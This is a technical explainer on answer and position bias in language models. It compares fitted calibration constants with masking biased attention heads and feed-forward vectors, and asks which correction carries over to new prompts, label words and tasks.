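# Whether internal corrections of answer bias transfer across prompts and tasks better than calibration constants

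## What is an answer bias, and what are the two ways of removing it?

A language model can classify text or answer multiple-choice questions. The user puts the text or question into a prompt, lists the permitted answers, and checks which one the model rates as the most probable next word. An answer bias is a consistent lean toward one label or option that the content of the input does not justify. Engineers have two broad ways of removing it. They can adjust the label probabilities after the model has produced them, or they can switch off the parts of the network that produce the lean. Either correction has to be fitted on some prompt and some task. It is an open question which correction still works, without refitting, when the prompt or task changes.

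Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) documented a well-known early case in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so that A, B, C and D were each the right answer 250 times. Over ten runs, the open model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time on average, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. An unbiased model would have chosen each letter about 25% of the time, whether it knew the answers or guessed. The bias also changes test scores. With the options in their original order, llama-30B got 53.1% of MMLU right. Its score rose to 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A and fell to 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D.

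Those models date from 2023, and the problem has shrunk since then, though unevenly. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 3.6 points, or 2.2 points with five solved examples in the prompt. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the gaps were 15.3 and 56.9 points. Models that reason at length before answering showed nearly no bias. Large models can still have the problem, since GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 20.8 points on a Chinese version of the test, even when instructed to think step by step. But answer bias now mostly affects smaller models that answer without reasoning first. Many of those have open weights, so outside researchers can switch off parts of them, which they can't do with GPT-5.2.

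### What the lean attaches to

The simplest answer bias is toward a particular label word. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally common topics, and it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose label names more often if they were frequent on the web (correlation 0.67), so its training text is a likely cause.

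Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question, and the last demonstration biases the model towards its label. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, three positive ones followed by a negative one. The model then labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were.

Multiple-choice questions add two more biases, one toward an option letter regardless of its text, and one toward a position in the list regardless of its letter. In an ordinary prompt D is always last, so a single ordering cannot separate the two. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, describes a system that answered A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22 over 50 questions. Those counts alone cannot show whether the system favored the letter D or the last position.

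Zheng and colleagues measure the bias in a way that does not depend on how often each letter is the right answer. They take the questions whose right answer is A and compute the share that the model gets right, do the same for the other letters, and report the standard deviation of these shares, which they call RStd. A model that is equally accurate for every letter scores zero. When all the right answers were at A, then all at B, C and D in turn, llama-30B's accuracies were 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2%, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.7 percentage points.

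Zheng and colleagues then ran two experiments, and gpt-3.5-turbo gave the clearest results. Its RStd on MMLU was 5.5. Scrambling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, separates letter from position, and this lowered RStd only to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the chosen option lowered it to 1.0. They conclude that the letters are the main cause of the bias. That seems right for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the results are less clear for other models, partly because removing the letters also changes how the answer is measured. With open models, they had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts. Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias without the letters, and in two Llama-2 models the bias even grew slightly on some benchmarks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, still lists the question of letter versus position as contested.

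Suppose a model favours whichever option comes first, and an engineer corrects this by lowering the score for the letter A. This works as long as A comes first, but if a new layout puts another letter first, the correction penalises the wrong option.

The subject matter of a task can also bias the answer. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked the open model GPT-J to label strings of random words as "neutral" or "hate". The model showed no preference when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from a dataset of tweets, even though such strings are unlikely to be hate speech.

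### Correcting the output

The output-side method is called calibration. Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a weighing scale before use. This sense of the word is unrelated to the more common one, in which a calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Calibration can work because answer bias often just shifts the model's probabilities toward one answer, without reducing its ability to tell the classes apart. In one of the sentiment prompts that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that many negative reviews were classified as positive at the usual cut-off of 50%. Raising the cut-off to 68% classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

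The procedure has two steps. The engineer first estimates the model's prior, meaning the probability it gives each label regardless of content, for instance by feeding it an empty input such as "N/A" or by moving the option texts around among the letters. After that, for every real input, the engineer divides each label's probability by its prior and takes the largest quotient. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, give a small example with a model that leans toward A:

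| Option | Observed probability | Prior | Quotient | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Before the division the answer is A, and after it the answer is B. (The original prints 1.0 as the quotient for C. That is a slip, and it does not affect the winner.)

Xu and colleagues describe this step as subtracting the prior, which looks like another slip, since they divide. On a different scale, though, it is exactly right. A model does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score called a logit, and the probabilities come from the logits by exponentiation. Write z(A) for the logit of A, and S for the sum of exp(z) over the four options. Then

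p(A) = exp(z(A)) / S

and dividing by the prior π(A) gives

p(A) / π(A) = exp(z(A) − ln π(A)) / S.

So dividing a probability by a number is the same as subtracting the logarithm of that number from the logit. Only differences between logits affect the answer, and B, C and D have equal priors, so the correction in the table amounts to lowering A's logit by ln 0.4 − ln 0.2, or about 0.69, relative to the others. This changes A's lead over B from ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, to a deficit of about 0.18.

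The 0.69 is a calibration constant, a fitted number that shifts or rescales the output by the same amount for every question. There is usually one per label. Here it overturns an answer of A only where A had less than twice the probability of the next most probable answer, so it does not change confident answers. This is consistent with what Zheng and colleagues found when they applied their version of the method to 20 models. The answers that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, and the new answer was typically among the model's original top two. Their method, that of Zhao and colleagues and that of Fei and colleagues all divide by an estimated prior, but they estimate it differently.

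Calibration needs the label probabilities, and some providers return only text. In that case, *GYROval* recommends asking each question several times with the options in different orders, and calls this the only workable remedy. This is slightly overstated, because Zheng and colleagues approximated the missing probabilities of gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers and counting them. Reordering requires extra runs on every question, but it uses no fitted numbers, so there is nothing that could fail to transfer.

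### Correcting the inside of the model

The internal method rests on a fact about how transformers, the networks behind current language models, do their arithmetic. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result on. The vector at any point is thus a running sum, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. At the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, the stream that leaves the top layer is

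starting vector + all that the attention heads added + all that the feed-forward vectors added.

An attention head brings in information from other positions in the text. It takes a weighted average of the transformed vectors of all tokens up to the current one, multiplies it by the head's own output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a biased head in the model Llama-2 7B. Head 29 of layer 16 puts much more weight on the last of two demonstrations than on the earlier one, whatever the right answer is, and still does so when the two are swapped. Head 19 in the same layer weights the two about equally on average, but on individual reviews it tends to favour the demonstration whose label matches the right answer. Its weights alone would have been enough to classify 35 of 40 test reviews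 correctly.

The feed-forward part of a layer works on one position at a time. It consists of many pairs of vectors, each with a key and a value. For each pair, the model multiplies the current stream by the key, applies a simple non-linear function to get a coefficient m, and adds m times the value vector to the stream. The value vector, called a "feed-forward vector", is fixed after training, so only m varies with the input. If m hardly changes between inputs, the model adds nearly the same vector to the stream each time, and if that vector favours one label, it biases the model towards that label almost regardless of the input.

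The output matrix, which turns the final stream into logits, shows which label a push favours. It has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of A is the dot product of the stream with A's column. Since the stream is a sum, so is the logit, and each head and feed-forward vector contributes its own share. Multiplying a single term, or the stream at an intermediate layer, by the output matrix is called the logit lens. Zhou and colleagues used it to add up the shares of Llama-2's feed-forward vectors without giving the model any input. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also predicted "positive" more often.

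The sum is an approximation. As McCormick (2025) points out in a tutorial, transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the vector non-linearly, so the terms do not simply add up. Later layers also compute their own terms from what earlier layers have added, so a head in the middle of the network can influence the answer in ways that its direct share in the logit does not show. The lens is also less reliable on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its readings can be hard to interpret even where it appears to work.

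Once a search has found the components that push toward one label whatever the input, the engineer can switch them off, which is called masking or ablation. This means setting the head's output, or the coefficient m, to zero and letting everything else run as before. The weights stay the same, and Zhou and colleagues report no extra computing time when the model answers.

Suppose that in the earlier example (the numbers are invented) one head adds 0.69 to the logit of A on every question, adds nothing to B, C or D, and affects no later layer. Masking this head lowers A's logit by 0.69 and changes the answer from A to B, as the division did. The two corrections differ when the head's contribution varies between questions. On a question where the head adds nothing to A, masking leaves A's logit unchanged, while calibration still subtracts 0.69. Working inside the model is attractive because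 the size of the correction follows the size of the bias. However, masking removes everything the head did, including any useful work.

### The claim that a repair at the source lasts

This picture easily leads to the strong claim that a bias repaired at its source stays repaired, whereas calibration constants treat a symptom and need estimating again for every new setting. A setting is a task together with a template (the fixed wording and layout into which each input goes) and a choice of demonstrations.

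Zhou and colleagues come close to saying this. They argue that outward biases, whatever triggers them, originate in attention heads and feed-forward vectors, which hold nearly all of a model's parameters. They conclude that masking the biased ones deals with the root causes and should keep the lean small "regardless of the difference in prompts". It is hard to dispute that the biases originate there, but so does everything else a transformer does. The strong claim requires that the *same* components produce the lean in every prompt, which does not follow. Their method does not rely on this either, because it searches for the biased components afresh for each prompt. They leave the search for one set that works for all prompts to future work.

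The half of the claim about constants has stronger initial support. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% when "N/A" replaced the review, and they note that changing the demonstrations, their order or the format would change this figure. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B was biased against option C when the prompt had no demonstrations and toward it when there were five. But they also found that priors estimated on one group of subjects worked reasonably well on others, and they advised a new estimate only when a change of domain is foreseeable. So the claim that constants "need estimating again for every new setting" looks too strong.

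Part of the claim can't be tested as stated. If the bias returns under a new prompt, a defender of internal repair can always reply that the masked heads were not its true source. The claim becomes testable if "source" is replaced with a definition such as "the components that a stated procedure picks out in a given setting". An engineer can then fit a mask and a set of constants in one setting (the source setting) and apply both unchanged in another (the target setting). The engineer compares these frozen corrections with re-fitted ones, made by running the same two procedures again in the target setting. If the strong claim is right, the frozen mask will leave about as little bias (measured by RStd, say) as the re-fitted mask, while the frozen constants will leave clearly more than the re-fitted constants. Either prediction could fail while the other holds. The same test can check a more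 modest claim, that a frozen mask leaves less bias than frozen constants in the target setting, even if both work less well there than in the source setting. The modest claim matters most to someone who has to choose one correction and cannot re-fit it.

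## What would have to stay the same for a correction to transfer?

A report that a correction for answer bias "works on new prompts" can mean that the engineer reused frozen constants, reused a frozen list of components to mask, or reran the fitting procedure for every prompt. Only the first two test transfer, because they require something learned in the source setting to hold in the target setting. Rerunning the procedure replaces the old constants or list with new ones.

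The main results of Zhao and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues both come from re-fitted corrections. When Zhou and colleagues varied the demonstrations, their order and the template, the accuracy of Llama-2 7B moved by 8 to 26 points without the correction and by less than 4 with it. Over 12 datasets, their re-fitted masks gave this model an average accuracy of 70.5%, against 68.7% for the best re-fitted calibration method and 67.1% for no correction. These results are good reasons to use the search wherever an engineer can repeat it. But they don't show whether a frozen mask would transfer, because two masks could each work well on their own prompt without sharing a single head.

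Re-fitting also takes much less work for calibration. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs three extra runs of the model per prompt and no labelled data. The search of Zhou and colleagues needs 20 labelled examples per class, or about 40 unlabelled ones, and has to try many combinations of thresholds. So a frozen mask would save more work than frozen constants, if it works.

### How much of the setting changes

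The table lists six ways a target setting can differ from the source setting, in rough order of severity. The templates in it are two that Zhou and colleagues used for film reviews.

| What changes | Source setting | Target setting |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | some film reviews | other film reviews, same prompt |
| Demonstrations | a positive example comes last | a negative example comes last |
| Template | "Review: … Sentiment: …" | "Input: … Prediction: …" |
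| Label words | positive / negative | good / bad |
| Subject domain | film reviews | reviews of household products |
| Task | judging a review | answering a four-option exam question |

Every correction has to work on new questions, since an engineer fits it on some and uses it on others. Transfer in the strict sense starts when the demonstrations change too. The changes are ranked here by how much of the prompt is new, which may not match how much damage they do. Zhao and colleagues kept the template and the same four demonstrations, changed only the order of the demonstrations, and saw the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model range from 54.3% to 93.4%.

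Changing the label words can even reverse the bias. Zhou and colleagues found that the feed-forward vectors of Llama-2 7B lean toward "positive" over "negative", and more strongly toward "good" over "bad". With "satisfied" and "disappointed", the vectors lean toward "disappointed", and so do the model's predictions. A correction that lowers the score of the favourable label would make this last bias worse. Changing the option symbols also changes the size of the bias. When Zheng and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo the same MMLU questions with different symbols, its RStd was 5.5 with A to D, 3.8 with 1 to 4, and 8.1 with the letters in brackets, while its accuracy stayed within 1.4 points.

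Published tests often change several of these things at once. Zhou and colleagues tried eight templates for film reviews. Three use the labels "Positive" and "Negative", while the other five use either "good" and "bad" or "Yes" and "No". If a frozen correction failed on one of those five, nobody could tell whether the new layout or the new labels caused it.

### What each frozen correction leaves behind

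We can use algebra to work out what each correction needs. Let p be a prompt, including its template, demonstrations, label words and task. For a chosen reference label, let b_y(p) be the average amount by which the logit of label y exceeds that of the reference under prompt p, taken over a set of questions in which each label is correct equally often. If the labels are "positive" and "negative" and the reference is "negative", b is the average log-odds of "positive", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "negative". A value of 0 means no bias, and a value of 1.0 means the model gives "positive" a probability of about 73% on a review that itself favours neither label.

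This definition assumes that the content of the questions averages out. That is a fair assumption for option letters, because an engineer can move each option text through all the letters in turn. Zheng and colleagues estimate their prior by averaging log-probabilities over such moves. The assumption is less safe for reviews. If positive reviews are easier to recognise than negative ones, b will be above zero even though the content justifies the model's answers.

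Because the logit is a sum of contributions, so is the bias:

b_y(p) = c_1(p) + c_2(p) + … + c_n(p)

Here c_i(p) is the average contribution of component i to the same logit difference, and the starting vector counts as a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's own contribution to a logit its "direct effect".

Now fit both corrections under a source prompt p0 and use them under a target prompt p1. The calibration constant is b_y(p0), the whole bias of the source setting, so the frozen constant leaves

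b_y(p1) − b_y(p0).

The frozen mask removes the contributions of the masked components, whatever size they have under p1. It leaves

the sum of c_i(p1) over all components that are not masked.

Frozen constants transfer only if the total bias stays the same, though individual contributions can change if the changes cancel. A frozen mask transfers only if the contributions of the unmasked components still add up to roughly zero, however much the bias from the masked components changes.

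Either method can do better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the engineer has masked a single head and the figures are log-odds in favour of "positive".

| Setting | Masked head | Everything else | Total bias | Left by frozen constant | Left by frozen mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Target one | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Target two | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

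In target one, the head adds much more bias than it did in the source setting. The mask removes all of the head's bias, but the constant removes only 1.0. A review that favours neither label therefore gets a 77% probability of "positive" with the constant, compared with 55% with the mask. In target two, the bias has moved from the head to the rest of the network, while the total has hardly changed. The constant is now nearly right, but the mask leaves the probability of "positive" at 71%. The claim that an internal correction will transfer assumes that most real changes of prompt resemble target one, and the algebra gives no reason to expect this.

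Both corrections can also increase the bias. If the head contributed 0.1 in some target setting and everything else 0.2, the constant would turn a bias of 0.3 toward "positive" into one of 0.7 toward "negative". If the head contributed −0.8 and everything else 0.9, the head would cancel nearly all of the other bias, and masking the head would raise the total from 0.1 to 0.9.

So far the comparison covers only the average contributions of heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the input. Masking the head, which sets its output to zero, removes both. Some of the deviation may be useful signal that makes "positive" more probable for reviews that are positive.

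Calibration cannot destroy signal in this way. With two labels, a constant shifts the log-odds of every review by the same amount, so the ranking of the reviews from most negative to most positive does not change. A badly chosen constant misplaces the cut-off, but a better constant can correct it. A mask can scramble the ranking itself, and then no cut-off will fully restore the accuracy. An engineer who measures only the remaining bias would miss this loss of accuracy.

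### Where the sum is only approximate

The formula for frozen constants is exact because the engineer subtracts them after the model finishes its computation. Normalisation and later layers complicate the sum for frozen masks, so their formula is only approximate.

The decomposition in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also leaves out the last normalisation step, which divides the final stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Masking a component changes the stream, and so changes the divisor to S′. Rushing and Nanda derive a formula which implies that the rest of the stream is then multiplied by S/S′. They measured this ratio for one head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. When they set the head to zero, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens, so everything else in the stream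 counted for more.

How much this matters depends on the quantity. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared each head's contribution under the simple sum in GPT-2 Small with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted that head from the final stream. The two differed on average by 49% of the actual change, and by zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation. That error is large for ranking heads by importance, but it is probably less serious for the bias left by a mask. Rescaling affects all labels alike, so in the example a ratio of 1.05 would turn a leftover of 0.2 into 0.21 and could not change which label comes out ahead.

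The effect on later layers is a bigger problem, because the formula treats the contributions of the unmasked components as independent of the mask. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same for single heads. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. The compensation they measured varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

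In target one, if later layers compensated for a quarter of the head's 2.0, the remaining bias would be 0.7 instead of 0.2. That is still less than the 1.2 left by the constant, but the amount of compensation could differ in the next prompt. Both studies were about how well a model predicts ordinary text or recalls facts, so they do not establish that later layers restore a *biased* push in the same way. If later layers instead amplified the head's push, masking the head would remove more bias than the sum predicts.

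Direct contributions can also be a poor guide to which heads matter at all. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that help a model find a fact in a long text. They ranked the heads by direct contribution to the right answer's logit, then by a causal test in which they altered a head and observed the effect on the answer. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. An engineer can work out how much bias a frozen constant will leave by comparing the model's outputs on the two prompts, but has to run the model with the frozen mask in the target setting to learn how much the mask will leave.

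### Why success in the source setting cannot decide the matter

In the source setting, masking the components that the internal method is designed to find is almost the same operation as subtracting a constant, so the correction that works better there isn't necessarily the one more likely to transfer.

The extreme case is a component whose output never varies. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves an exact result for this case. Suppose the next layer multiplies its inputs a by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector v, and that input number j always equals c. Then

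W·a + v = W′·a′ + (v + c·w_j),

where w_j is the column of W that belongs to input j, and W′ and a′ are what remains after deleting that column and that input. An input that never changes is thus indistinguishable from a fixed addition. It follows that setting this input to zero is the same as subtracting c·w_j on every question. If the next layer is the output matrix, and normalisation is left aside, the engineer has subtracted a constant from each logit, which is what calibration does. If the component sits lower down, the engineer has subtracted a constant vector from the stream, and the later layers still process the result.

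Real components vary a little from question to question. Asiaee also shows that, when a unit feeds the logits directly, replacing it with its average changes the logits by a mean squared amount equal to its variance times the squared length of w_j. The same reasoning gives the difference between masking a component and subtracting a constant. Suppose the head in the example contributes 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions. Masking it and subtracting 0.8 would then typically differ by about 0.05 in log-odds, and would give different answers only on questions where the model was almost undecided.

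Engineers already rely on this near-equivalence when they prune networks to make them smaller. The method in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) deletes neurons whose output hardly varies and adds their average output to the next layer's fixed vector. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same compensation in language models. Pruning keeps the average to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but a bias correction has to discard it because the average is the bias. Replacing a biased head's output with its mean, a common alternative to zeroing it in interpretability research, would therefore keep the bias.

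Setting a component's output to zero also has a drawback. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an output can harm a model. The replacement removes information that later layers needed, and the new value can itself distort what those layers compute, since zero may be a value that never occurred in training. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that end with one of two names, and looked for the constant output that did the least damage for each component. For the median component, that constant did only 11% of the damage that zero did, so most of the harm from zeroing came from the distortion, not the lost information.

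Li and Janson chose their best constants to reproduce the original model's predictions, including any bias, so these constants would not remove it. An engineer could look for a replacement value that favours no label and is still similar to what later layers normally receive. But that value would also be fitted, so someone would still need to test whether it transfers.

The search of Zhou and colleagues selects components whose contribution hardly varies across questions. It measures this variation under a single prompt, with the template and demonstrations held fixed, so the selected components may still vary when either changes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the head that attends to the last demonstration adds 0.8 toward "positive" on every question when a positive example comes last, and 0.8 toward "negative" when a negative example does. When the last example is positive,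 masking the head and subtracting 0.8 from "positive" have the same effect. When it is negative, masking still removes the push, but subtracting the same constant doubles it to 1.6.

If a feed-forward vector instead adds the same amount under every prompt, the mask and the constant would also agree in the target setting, and neither would transfer better. A mask transfers better only if its components are steady across questions but change across prompts, and the rest of the network stays neutral as they change. Accuracy in the source setting cannot show whether these conditions hold.

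### When the labels themselves change

Each calibration constant is fitted to a particular label. An engineer who has fitted one constant for "positive" and one for "negative" has no constant to subtract when the answers are A, B, C and D. Using the "positive" constant for A because both come first in their lists would be arbitrary. Even two multiple-choice tests may use different labels. Zheng and colleagues used a benchmark with five options, and a prior estimated on four-option questions has no value for E. Their transfer test covered only four-option questions.

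A partial way around this is to fit a constant for every token in the vocabulary, as Zhao and colleagues did for tasks in which GPT-3 had to write a free answer. Their list of about 50,000 numbers includes an entry for "A". But if the engineer estimated that entry with a film-review prompt, it measures how readily the model writes "A" where a word such as "positive" would normally go. There is little reason to think this predicts the model's preference among four exam options.

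A mask does not have this limit, because an engineer can switch off head 29 of layer 16 in Llama-2 7B for any prompt or task, but this may not help. A head that favours the last demonstration cannot cause that bias in a prompt without demonstrations. The label words also matter, because each has its own column in the output matrix. A head whose output separates "positive" from "negative" by 0.8 may not separate A from B at all, in which case masking it would have no direct effect on a bias toward A.

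An irrelevant mask can also do harm, because the useful signal it removes depends on the task. Gema and colleagues disabled 50 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B, using a gentler method than zeroing. The model recalled well-known facts and did arithmetic as well as before, but its accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. They had picked these heads for their importance to retrieval, so a bias mask would probably cause a smaller drop. Still, someone who tested only factual recall and arithmetic would have concluded that all 50 heads were safe to disable.

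## Do fitted calibration constants carry over to new prompts and tasks?

Calibration constants carry over fairly well between subjects when the template and option letters stay the same. They look less reliable when the demonstrations change, and there is little evidence about new templates or label words. How well a constant carries over depends partly on the estimation method, because each method ties the constant to different features of the original setting.

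### How engineers estimate the constants

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration. The engineer keeps the whole prompt C, including its demonstrations, and puts a placeholder where the real input would go. The usual version, as Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe it, uses three placeholders: "N/A", a marker that stands for a missing word, and an empty string. The prior of label y is then

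π(y) = the average of p(y | placeholder, C) over the three placeholders.

Since C is part of the formula, the constants are specific to one template and one set of demonstrations in one order. They reflect the subject matter only to the extent that the template and demonstrations reveal it.

Fei and colleagues bring in the subject matter with domain-context calibration. The engineer pools the words of some unlabelled texts from the task, draws as many words at random as an average text contains, and runs the model on the resulting string. After 20 such strings,

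π(y) = (1/20) × the sum of p(y | random string, C) over the 20 strings.

A shuffled string contains the domain's vocabulary but no statement that could justify a label. These constants therefore depend on both the prompt and the domain.

Reif and Schwartz's leave-one-out calibration uses the demonstrations already in the prompt. For each demonstration, it removes that example from the prompt, gives its text to the model as a new input, and records the label probabilities. If the demonstration stayed in the prompt, the model could copy the answer. The method averages the results within each label and then across labels, so that a prompt with six positive examples and two negative ones doesn't make the model look biased toward "positive".

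Batch calibration uses the model's probabilities on the whole set of inputs it has to classify. The simplest version averages these probabilities and treats the average as the prior. But the average reflects both the model's bias and the true proportions of the labels. Suppose an unbiased model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 every time, and 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive. The average probability of "positive" is then 0.74, even though the model has no bias. Dividing by this prior would lower the log-odds of "positive" by about 1.05, enough to classify a review as negative when the model gave it a 70% probability of being positive. Constants from this batch would also be wrong for the next batch if its reviews were evenly split.

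Han and colleagues proposed prototypical calibration in 2023. It replaces the single constant per label with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, fitted to the model's output probabilities on ordinary inputs. Each cluster stands for one label, and a new input gets the label of its most probable cluster. The clusters depend on the prompt and on the inputs used to fit them.

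For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". They assume that the probability of a letter is a product of two things, a preference for the letter and a belief in the text beside it:

p(letter i) = π(i) × u(text beside i) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The engineer runs the same question in four cyclic orders, each time moving every option text one place along, so that each text stands beside each letter exactly once. Taking logarithms and averaging over the four orders gives

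average of ln p(i) = ln π(i) + average of ln u over all four texts − average of ln Z.

The last two terms are the same for every letter, so the engineer can ignore them, exponentiate the averages on the left, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives π without requiring the right answer.

In an invented example with two options, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 after the two answer texts are swapped. The log-odds of A are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the model's preference for A, which corresponds to a prior of 0.71. Subtracting 0.90 from 1.39 leaves 0.49 for the text that was beside A in the first order, so without the bias that text would have a probability of 0.62.

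PriDe estimates priors on a small sample of questions, often 5%, and averages them. It then divides the model's option probabilities on all other questions by that average, so it relies on the priors transferring between questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors stayed stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions.

### Constants that fail where they were fitted

A constant that fails in a new setting may not be failing because the setting changed, since contextual calibration often fails even on the prompt it was estimated for. Fei and colleagues tested it on three sets of tweets about hate, irony and offensive language, chosen because their vocabulary strongly biases GPT-J. The scores are average macro-F1, which weights every class equally.

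| Model | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

These failures happen partly because a placeholder can have its own bias. On three sets of reviews, calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" made it lean further toward "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s strengthened the lean. Calibrating with random English words did not have this effect.

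Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks, a much wider range. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all overall. In instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, it could lower performance and made the bias substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but with eight or more it mostly failed to improve the instruction-tuned models.

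They suspect that instruction-tuned models react oddly to placeholders and shuffled words because they saw few such inputs in training. Their leave-one-out method uses real texts, and it clearly beat both other methods with 8 or 16 demonstrations. This result is consistent with their suspicion but does not confirm it, because the method also differs in other ways, such as balancing the labels.

### A new subject

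Zheng and colleagues tested whether fitted constants transfer between domains. They used PriDe to estimate the prior on 5% of the questions in one domain, then applied it unchanged to another. The five domains were the four subject groups of MMLU (STEM, social science, humanities and "others") and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The prompts had no demonstrations, and the results are averages over 20 models.

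The debiasing carried over reasonably well. Accuracy fell slightly when the domains were far apart, such as from STEM or the humanities to ARC, so they advise making a new estimate before a predictable change of domain.

Even a slight fall matters here, because PriDe adds little accuracy to begin with. With a prior from ARC itself, it lowered the average RStd on ARC by 5.6 points but raised average accuracy by only 1.3 points. The effect also varies between models. Llama-2 70B had an RStd of 4.1 on MMLU, and PriDe raised it to 5.7 even though the prior came from MMLU. When a model has so little bias, a small error in the constant can outweigh the correction.

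The test changed only the subject. Every question had four options labelled A to D, and the template was the same except for the subject's name. All 20 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Constants for meaningful label words probably depend more on the subject of the text than constants for letters do. GPT-J leaned toward "hate" over "neutral" only when the random words came from the tweets, so a constant fitted on random English words would not correct any of this bias, which is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 in log-odds.

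Fei and colleagues then gave the same task other label names. With "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", it made little difference whether they calibrated on English words or on words from the tweets. This is a small transfer test, since the English words come from outside the task's domain. The constants carried over when the labels had little to do with hate speech. PriDe's constants may carry over between exam subjects for the same reason, since option letters have little to do with the subject, though Fei and colleagues' comparison covers one model and one dataset.

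However, the best score on these tweets came from the labels "neutral" and "hate" with constants estimated on the tweets themselves. An engineer who switches to the portable labels "X" and "Y" to avoid estimating the constants again loses some accuracy.

The domain can matter even when the task and labels seem similar. Fei and colleagues measured how much the prior shifts when random words from a dataset replace random English words. Among sentiment datasets, the shift was fairly small for film reviews but much larger for financial statements and lines of poetry. Constants fitted on film reviews would therefore be risky to use on financial news.

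### New demonstrations

Changing the demonstrations is a bigger problem. Without demonstrations, llama-30B avoided C, but with five it favoured C, so a constant fitted without demonstrations would strengthen the bias towards C when the five are added. Zheng and colleagues found no pattern in such changes within a family of models, so an engineer can't predict the change in one model from the change in a smaller or larger version.

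Zheng and colleagues also repeated their cross-domain test with five demonstrations in the prompt. The constants transferred slightly less well than before, which they expected because demonstrations affect the bias and each domain had its own demonstrations. They did not test whether a prior estimated without demonstrations carries over to a prompt with five, which is the case where llama-30B's preference reverses.

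Reif and Schwartz report how much the bias depends on the choice of demonstrations. For each task, they gave the base version of Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight demonstrations. Their bias score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's average label probabilities and equal probabilities, computed so that each label counts equally. With two labels, this is how far the average probability of the favoured label is above 50%.

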